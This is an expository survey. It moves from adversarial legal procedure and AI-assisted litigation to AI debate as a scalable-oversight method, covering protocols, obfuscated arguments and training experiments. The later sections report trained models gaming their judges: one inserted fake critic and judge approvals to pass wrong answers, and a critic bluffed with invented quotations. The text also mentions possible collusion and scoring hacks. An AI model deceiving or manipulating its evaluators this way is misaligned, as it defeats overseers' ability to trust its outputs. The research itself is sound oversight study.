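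In all these cases the arbiter decides who testifies. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let the parties decide and find that they never both testify. Suppose everyone expects damages of about 100 and testifying costs 5. If the true figure is between 95 and 105, neither party testifies, and the arbiter awards 100. If it is 110, only the plaintiff testifies and claims almost 111, and the arbiter subtracts the exaggeration. This saves money when the first guess is nearly right, but small errors go uncorrected. An arbiter who cares a great deal about errors, or hardly at all, therefore does better by deciding who testifies.

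In this model, as in Milgrom and Roberts's, the judge draws an inference from a party's silence. That inference fails when a party is silent because they don't know how to respond or can't afford a lawyer.

### Trials in the laboratory

*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek that tested the two procedures in 2000. Two people argued over a stake before a referee. "Mr. Right" deserved to win, while "Mr. Wrong" held a hidden fact that would discredit his own case. In the adversarial version, the two parties developed and presented all the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning and the parties were only witnesses.

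When only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial version did better on both measures. This fits the theory well, since an opponent is useful if he has some idea what to ask about. Without the clue, Mr. Right was like a drug company that can't test its rival's product.

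Block and Parker later looked at the trials in which the decisive fact never came out. The inquisitorial referees remained more accurate, contrary to Shin's theory. The adversarial referees were more likely to split the stake equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole would expect when opposing arguments cancel out. Other experiments favour adversarial procedure. Thibaut and colleagues found in 1972 that hearing two opposed presenters instead of one reduced the effect of a decision-maker's earlier bias. In a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, competition between two expert witnesses led both to tell the truth.

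To measure what the parties spend, Guerra and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 234 students in Lausanne, who played a doctor and a patient disputing damages of 100. The higher spender won, except that the party in the right received a head start of 20 in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. The larger head start represented a judge who finds out more without the parties' help.

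In equilibrium, each player would spend an average of 40 in the adversarial version and 15 in the inquisitorial one. Players actually spent an average of 53.1 and 40.6. Two opponents in the adversarial version therefore spent about 106 between them competing for 100, similar to the overspending in laboratory lobbying contests. Spending fell as players gained experience.

In another version, the players could settle before trial. About 51% of adversarial cases settled, compared with 43.5% of inquisitorial ones, probably because players gain more by avoiding a more expensive trial. Those who failed to settle then spent more in court, 74.6 each under the adversarial rules. Failed talks may have made them angry, or only the most stubborn players may have gone to trial.

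Verdicts were also more accurate in the inquisitorial version, but this is weak evidence about real judges. They were more accurate because the experimenters gave the party in the right a larger head start. If an investigating judge sometimes backs the wrong party, that party gets the head start instead. The experiment is better evidence about cost. People spent less when the judge did more of the work, though the drop was smaller than theory predicts.

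### Cheaper legal work for both sides

AI can now do much of the drafting and research that makes lawyers expensive. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that clients may not benefit. They distinguish a lawyer's outputs, such as motions and briefs, from the outcomes that clients want, such as a favourable settlement. If the outcome depends on whose legal work is better, and AI makes both sides more productive, each side has to produce more and better work to get the same result. In Tullock's contest, too, total spending stayed the same when effort became cheaper.

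Litigation was already expensive enough for this to matter. According to a 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues cite, patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 per side, so the two sides together typically spent at least as much as was at stake.

Their main historical evidence comes from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. Each side must search its own documents at its own expense. The requesting side can hurt its opponent by asking for far too much, and the responding side can hit back by handing over so much that the useful pages are buried. One set of lawyers printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them illegible and to nauseate the opposing lawyers. Lawyers use these tactics to get a better settlement, because the party facing higher costs will usually accept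 worse terms.

Computers can find a word in a million pages faster than a clerk can, which should have made discovery cheaper, but companies also began to keep many more documents, which gave lawyers more to request and more to bury. Among the 200 largest American companies, average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Discovery accounts for between a third and a half of the cost of cases that use it. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

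These figures suggest that digital tools did not make litigation cheap, but they can't show that the tools made it more expensive, because companies may have faced more or larger lawsuits in 2008 than in 2000. Defence lawyers also have an interest in portraying discovery as excessive. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited and claim only that adversarial procedures don't turn higher productivity into lower costs by default.

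Some of the extra work could still be worthwhile. If AI finds the one damning email among a million documents, the judgment may be more accurate at the same total cost. Curl and colleagues doubt that such gains would always outweigh the burden on the courts. With more filings, judges either take longer or delegate more to assistants. A judge's attention resembles a commons, since each party gains from adding another brief while everyone waiting for a hearing bears the delay. Gentzkow and Kamenica's assumption that nobody can drown out the evidence also looks least safe here.

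Judges have some control over this because federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case. If documents become cheaper to review, a judge may let the parties request more of them, which would eliminate the saving, or may hold the volume steady so that the parties keep it. The reforms that Curl and colleagues survey include new methods of case management and wider use of arbitration. Their argument does not apply to work without an opponent, such as estate planning, where AI can lower the price.

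### People with no lawyer at all

In many American lawsuits only one side has a lawyer, so there is no arms race between opposing lawyers. The number of debt collection suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70% of the defendants lose by default because they never respond. Many of the suits have no merit, so a judge who took a defendant's silence as an admission would often be wrong.

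Here, cheaper legal help could improve the result. In the telephone companies' dispute, the rent was wrong because arguing cost one side more. Lowering only that side's cost would raise total spending but correct the decision. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) similarly argues that people with higher legal costs may have to accept smaller settlements, especially if their opponent has a lawyer, and that affordable AI advice could narrow the difference.

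It is uncertain whether AI will lower the weaker side's costs more than the stronger side's. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that better models will mostly help people who already know which facts and documents to give them, and knowing that usually takes a lawyer. It also cites a finding that training models to reason makes them, on average, 24% worse at declining to answer when they should. Someone without legal training probably won't notice an invented precedent, though a lawyer may.

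Rules against practising law without a licence may also keep debtors from getting this help. New York offers them a tick-box form for responding to a suit, but one of the options is "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay. When the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, it needed a court's protection from these rules, and an appeals court later struck that protection down. It is unclear whether an AI system may give the same advice.

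More people seem to be going to court without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, 11.33% of plaintiffs had no lawyer, a share that had barely changed for years. After the release, the share averaged 16.94%, rising by about three percentage points a year to reach 22.3% in the last quarter of the data. The average number of cases filed without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter, while the number filed by lawyers fell by about 3%.

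The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, so Cohen-Sasson also examined the text of 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers and flagged those whose style suggested AI drafting, using a threshold based on complaints from before ChatGPT. After subtracting expected false positives, 13.9% of the recent complaints written without a court template looked AI-drafted. Flagged complaints cited far more legal authorities than the others and came more often from first-time filers. But 61.1% of them ended in dismissal, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged complaints, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win.

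Cohen-Sasson concludes that a complaint can look more professional without being more effective. The comparison doesn't show whether AI made any particular complaint worse, because people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it. It also doesn't show whether these plaintiffs gained from going to court. For someone who would otherwise never have sued, even a modest chance of a settlement may be an improvement. Defendants and courts, however, spend time and money on the complaints that fail.

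These figures cover people who start federal lawsuits, but the debtors who lose by default are defendants, mostly in state courts. These debtors have more to gain from filing an adequate reply than from improving it, because a meritless suit may succeed only if nobody answers it.

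## AI debate as a set of rules: when a lie is harder to defend than to expose

In court, opposed lawyers inform a judge who knows less about the case than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using opposed AI systems in much the same way. Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers, but this fails when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers call the search for a way around this problem scalable oversight. In AI debate, a second AI system helps the judge by attacking the first one's answer.

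Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains only when the other loses. Alice and Bob can be two copies of one system, which keeps them equally strong. Once the system is trained, users can skip the debate and read the answer, because a system that has learned to survive attacks should give answers it can defend.

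AI debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Unlike lawyers, they don't have to argue for an assigned side, and they may give the same answer.

A debate also follows a single line of argument. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare everything about the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob has already named something better than her original answer.

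Irving and colleagues tested the rules on pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, but 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Accuracy was 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, which shows how much a rule against changing one's story can matter. The debaters were search programs that could consult the judge as often as they liked, so the test is weak evidence about arguments in words before a human judge.

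### Tracing a false total to one receipt

Suppose a company has eight receipts, for 12, 7, 30, 5, 9, 14, 21 and 2. They add up to 100, but Alice says 110. The judge has no time to add them up and asks Alice to split her total into two subtotals, one for each half of the receipts. Bob then chooses which subtotal to dispute, and Alice has to split that one too.

| Claim in dispute | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
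|---|---|---|---|
| All eight receipts total 110 | 54 + 56 | 54 + 46 | the last four |
| Receipts 5 to 8 total 56 | 33 + 23 | 23 + 23 | receipts 5 and 6 |
| Receipts 5 and 6 total 33 | 9 + 24 | 9 + 14 | receipt 6 |

The judge looks at receipt 6, sees 14 instead of 24, and rules for Bob. Hiding the extra 10 somewhere else or spreading it over several receipts would not have helped Alice. Her two figures must always add up to the claim she is defending, so if that claim is false, at least one of them is false too. If she had said 100 at the start, she could have given the true figure at every step, and Bob could not have won.

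With a million receipts, the debate takes 20 halvings, and the judge still reads one receipt. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. No judge could count them all, but a judge can quickly test whether a single number is prime.

### What a weak judge could settle in principle

Computer scientists call a method polynomial-time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They treat this as a rough standard for what is practical. Slower methods often need twice as many steps for each symbol added to the question, and the total soon exceeds what any computer can do.

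A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only fairly easy questions. If one debater, Alice, proposes a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a second debater, Bob, may reply, the judge can also settle whether Alice has a statement that no reply by Bob can defeat. With each extra turn, the judge can settle questions that depend on one more statement or reply.

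Irving and colleagues consider debates in which the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. They show that for any question in a class called PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer takes. One example is which player wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

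Go also shows why a short debate can be enough. The best first move depends on a huge tree of possible games, which a novice could never explore. But if two perfect players play out a single game, the novice only has to count the score, because either player would have played a better move if there had been one.

Optimal play is a strong assumption. Both debaters need unlimited computing power to always find the best statement, and the judge must do the final check correctly. Irving and colleagues therefore presented the result as an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Training also might not lead to optimal play. Two debaters could both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

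Later work has returned to these gaps. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (November 2026) notes that the original proposal mentions the zero-sum game without formally analysing it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any study of scalable oversight should centre on learning, though it acknowledges that it is tempting to conclude that people could supervise systems that solve PSPACE problems.

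### Errors that neither debater can find

Bob won the dispute over the receipts because he could add up each half himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when a debater can't check each part himself. They ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error.

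Factoring is a simple example. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding any, and for some numbers nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that such a number has no factors. She picks a value X and says there are no factors below X and none above it. Bob knows at least one of these statements is false, but to say which, he would have to know something about where the factors are.

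Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, since Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves nothing. They worried more about the physics arguments, because those looked like honest arguments.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but neither debater knows which. Alice can then split each of the two in a similar way, and keep going.

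After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false. If Bob guesses which branch to dispute each time, he reaches the false step once in 1,024 debates. In the other 1,023, the judge checks a true step and rules for Alice. To have an even chance of finding the error, Bob would need the judge to check 512 steps. Ten more rounds would produce more than a million steps. Alice can lie easily, but Bob can almost never refute her, which is the reverse of what the proposal needs.

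Bob could say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. A judge who accepts this objection will reject many true conclusions, but ignoring it would mean accepting many false ones. Honest arguments in the physics debates could be long and fragile too. Some already had about 30 steps when the debaters had written out less than half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

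Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. This leaves out much of what experts know. A physicist may be justifiably confident in an answer because of long experience, without being able to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

### Writing out the whole argument

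One remedy is to ban unfinished arguments. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob goes through them all and points to one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can't get lost in branches that Alice hasn't written yet.

The name refers to less work for both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs to do only a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as the argument gets longer, provided that small differences in how people judge single steps can't add up to a large difference in the answer.

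Steps can involve opinion as well as calculation. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its method is clearly flawed. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is clear, say 75%. If Bob objects, the organisers put the question to human raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree.

The protocol works only if the whole argument can be written down in steps that people can judge, and if the debaters can predict those judgments accurately. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works. Barnes and Christiano's physicist might know the answer but have no such argument.

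### Putting odds on each step

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to unfinished arguments but no longer ask Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Her reward grows with the size of his error, but only if she has the direction right. In the last round, Bob's estimate is compared with a human judgment.

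Suppose Alice supports a false claim with a ten-part argument. One part is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the earlier rules, Bob had to name the false part and would usually fail. Now he can give each part a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice can't show that any estimate is far off unless she knows which part is false. If she picks a part and hides the error among ten more parts, Bob's estimates in that round are off by at most 1%, and she can earn almost nothing.

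A dishonest Bob can use the same trick. If all ten parts are true and the conclusion needs every one, he can give each a 10% chance of being false and insist that the conclusion is false. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each part. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that still holds despite small errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ × ε. When ten parts must all be true, ρ is 10. Now suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

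If Alice has a stable argument and can answer correctly about every part of it, she can win against any Bob. If she lies, a Bob with comparable computing power can keep her gains low. This second guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that Alice settles on a strategy before Bob adapts to it. Chen, Li and Xun, who co-wrote the paper, found an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version and fixed it by redefining stability in a version dated July 2026.

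The drawback is that Alice may know the truth and still lose, if every argument she can find for it is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

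Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence behind it. They leave open how often such evidence is available, and whether a human judge could tell that it is independent. A judge might, for example, mistake five studies that share one faulty dataset for strong support.

### How little the judge has to read

Human attention is scarce, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits (binary digits) a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They found that for any question debate can settle in principle, this number need only be proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They put it at about 20 bits for a question a million bits long.

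The saving comes from having the debaters do the judge's work. Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have made, and Bob locates one faulty step. If the calculation has 1,024 steps, the location takes 10 bits. The judge reads those 10 bits, one bit for the result of the disputed step, and two for its inputs, which makes 13 in all. No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the question, even if the judge chooses at random what to read.

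The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help against obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with limited computing power could reduce the judge's reading as much. Reading less also makes each bit matter more, since a mistake about one of the 13 can reverse the verdict.

### Sampling a claim at random

A newer protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes some of the weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. After Alice splits her claim into parts, Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses immediately, or pick one of the parts at random, with odds he calculates from the structure of her argument.

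Suppose Alice says that most of 99 papers support some conclusion. If she lists 66 as supporting it but most of the 99 do not, at least 17 of the 66 are false entries. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one-in-four chance of catching a lie. If she lists only 50, a single false entry could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out. He can instead object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses.

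Each paper may need its own argument, so the debate can go down several levels. Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 ÷ ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, his chance is at least 1 in 64, and 300 debates would catch a liar about 99% of the time. If each argument has 99 parts, a full check would cover nearly a million claims. Bob needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on her statements, but not which of them are false.

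This protocol applies to the same kinds of questions as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees are stronger. They hold for every question instead of on average, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that if the only way to learn what people would judge is to ask them, no protocol can need substantially fewer human judgments for the same argument. In the 1,024-step argument, Alice splits each claim into two parts that must both be true, so ρ is 2, and ten levels give Bob a chance of 1 in 1,024, no better than guessing. The organisers must either refuse such arguments or run an enormous number of checks to separate the true ones from the false ones.

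### What depends on the opponent and what on the judge

These protocols offer two kinds of guarantee. One is that an honest Alice with a suitable argument for a true claim will win even if Bob lies, provided that the judge gets the final check right.

Debate is also meant to make false claims fail, which requires Bob to want to expose them. If he had said nothing about the receipts, the judge would have accepted 110. The zero-sum reward gives him a reason to speak up and leaves the debaters nothing to gain from a truce like the one between the telephone companies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but saw that they could then collude by telling consistent lies. They also warned that a very capable debater might hack the scoring system so that both sides win forever.

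Bob has to be able, as well as willing, to expose Alice's lies. Irving noted in the 2025 discussion that if Alice is a stronger or very different system, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't answer. Prover-estimator debate therefore assumes that the two have similar knowledge and skills.

An opponent is not always necessary. Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical judge could learn the truth from one interested party, and computer scientists have shown that a weak judge can check a single powerful system on any question in PSPACE. But those methods need an exact description of how the judge decides, which nobody has for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that the results fail without one, which is why they make the debaters compete.

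Competition can't correct a judge who gets the last step wrong. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues thought debate would work above some threshold of judging ability, but didn't know whether people reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle judges who make mistakes on some questions.

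Even a small error rate in the judge weakens the sampling protocol. With a perfect judge, an honest Alice never loses, so one loss in 300 debates exposes a liar. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose about three of the 300, while a liar might lose only about eight. More debates would help tell them apart if the errors were random, but not if Bob could steer the debate towards claims that the judge usually gets wrong, which training rewards him for learning to do.

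Holland, Zhu and Xue found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that even when a debate leads to a correct verdict, debaters can still pursue other aims through the true points they choose and how they present them.

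## AI debate in practice: trained debaters and the judges they try to win over

A debater that trains against one judge for long enough may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of learning to be right. Researchers call this judge hacking.

Most early experiments tested whether reading a debate helps a judge pick the right answer, without training the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people did not help human judges answer questions about long passages. In 2023, debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of the model GPT-4 did not. Studies from 2024 found clear gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and less consistent gains when everyone saw the same material. A few teams had begun to train debaters but assigned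 each one a side, so the debaters could not learn to choose the true answer.

### A solver, a critic and a judge that never changes

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The model played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and then a critique of that solution as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Training did not change the judge.

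The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Their rewards from the judge always added up to 1, which made the game zero-sum. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to repeat whatever earned it a reward.

The researchers kept the correct answers out of this training and used them to see when the judge was wrong. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, much as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her with the correct answers as her reward.

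| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% | falls |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% | holds steady |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | levels off |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain is only two percentage points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because their method treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

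What happened after the peak matters more, because debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research. A developer training on such a task can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop. Without Bob, Alice got worse when trained for too long, but her rising reward made it look as if she was improving.

The judge became less reliable over the same period. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a judge's verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Suppose Alice solves 70 out of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 66 of her correct solutions and 6 of her wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.76. Now suppose she learns to make wrong solutions look right, and the judge accepts 69 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.93 although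 she solves no more problems, and the coefficient drops to 0.33. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

### What Alice learned when nobody could object

In one of the problems, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The correct answer is 704, but late in the training without Bob, Alice answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. She had assumed that letter 9 always comes next, but it may arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch.

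Alice then added fake comments to her solution, in which Bob said he could find no flaws and the judge said the logic was clean. The real judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, this kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of her solutions, and by 60% it appeared in nearly all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

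With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or failed to justify. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, for instance asking whether the numbers had to be real, but this rarely won him a majority of the votes.

Bob's instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and asked him to confirm any correct solution. Early in training he often conceded, but later he almost never did, because each vote for Alice reduced his reward. Instructions to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behavior. When a prompt told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore it and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, since a dishonest habit from earlier training might be harder to train away.

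### Why Bob needed a word limit

Bob has an advantage even when the debaters are equally skilled, because he reads Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any critique he might make. In preliminary runs with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that the judge rejected nearly everything, so a correct solution was rewarded hardly more than a wrong one and she had nothing left to learn from.

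The researchers restored the balance by penalising critiques that ran over a word limit. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and Alice reached a similar peak accuracy under all three, even though Bob became more aggressive at 150 words, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. The limit applied only to what the judge could read, so Bob could still reason privately at any length.

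A short critique can be enough to expose a wrong answer. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, and her answer depended on a sum that no three positive numbers could produce. Bob explained this in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against her after a very long check of its own. But some errors take longer to explain, so a word limit cuts real objections along with padding, and a judge who never hears them may accept a flawed solution. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players, and they want to find a less restrictive method than a word limit.

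Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie as long as Alice improves, because only her answer matters once training is over, as in the original proposal. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the merits of the case. They were still disappointed by his critiques, which mixed real objections with text in capital letters and demands that the judge find a catastrophic flaw.

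In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached under the normal judge with a single critique. Her reply made no difference under the normal judge, which was harder for Bob to mislead.

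A further test suggests why debate did worse than training on the correct answers. Bob learned to label solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for correct labels, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct label. So he could learn to tell which solutions were correct but had trouble persuading the judge, whose verdicts may have been too erratic or too hard to change for him to learn from.

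### Experiments that went differently

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which Alice's accuracy also rose but judge hacking got worse. Bob learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge began to reject many correct ones. In a longer format, he learned to agree with Alice at first and then denounce her solution in his final turn, when she could no longer answer.

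Alice was able to improve under such a judge because correct solutions still had a better chance of a reward than wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepts 30% of her correct solutions and 10% of her wrong ones, it rejects most of the correct ones, but being right still triples her chance of a reward. Her incentive disappears only if the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, which is roughly what would happen if Bob won every debate.

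Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems and usually tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the team limited the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic with little left to learn about finding errors may learn to persuade instead. The other team's critic also had a looser word limit, which let it write several hundred words. Since the DeepMind critic also hacked its judge until the researchers restrained it, the looser limit may explain at least as much as the easier problems do. Settling this would take runs that change one feature at a time.

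It is also unclear whether Bob needs training. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, training Alice against a frozen critic worked no better than training her without one. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that works on scalable oversight, found that an untrained critic seemed to be enough. The group imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring the ones that did best with the judge. On programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge liked most lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but favouring the most effective critiques didn't clearly help further.

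The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of a few dozen samples puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run does. In a long run, Alice has time to learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar point, and suggests that optimising the critic may help only once Alice has learned to exploit an untrained one. Its main tests covered just 28 questions.

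Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. They used small Llama models, mostly one with a billion parameters, on questions about long passages, and had stronger models check the final claims. Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%, and his estimates in a sample debate were close to 50% even though he could read the passage. Alice's strategy barely changed from the start of training to the end, and her reward was mostly negative. The parts she gave often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

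Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that favour honesty in theory may not give a model anything it can learn from. The warning is fair, because the theory assumes that Bob's estimates are good and that Alice can find his mistakes. Their abstract also describes agents that exploit Bob's weaknesses, but the data show that neither player learned much. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The debates were too shallow to contain the long obfuscated arguments that this protocol is meant to defeat, so whether it can defeat them remains open. At DeepMind, by contrast, Alice and Bob began with a model that could already solve many of the problems and write a coherent critique.

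### When a critique helps a judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic is useful. Without training any models, they compared debate with a version in which the stronger model defended its own answer unopposed. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree with the answer.

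Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong answers; the share the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

In the pairings that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough for a gain. When the critic knew no more than the judge, its critique added little.

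The judge also did less of its own checking when there was a critic. With OpenAI's open models as debater and judge, researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. When there was a critic, the judge summarised the critique as if it were a witness's testimony. If a judge stops checking because someone else seems to have done it, this can cancel out the benefit of a second opinion.

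In the pairings that showed no gain, both conditions failed together, so we can't tell from this experiment which one matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that later rebuttals added almost nothing to the first critique. This fits the DeepMind result under the normal judge. The rebuttal that helped the handicapped judge came after Bob had learned to bluff, which untrained critics seldom do.

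### People as judges

Most of this research uses AI judges because training requires far more verdicts than people could give. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and AI judges. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

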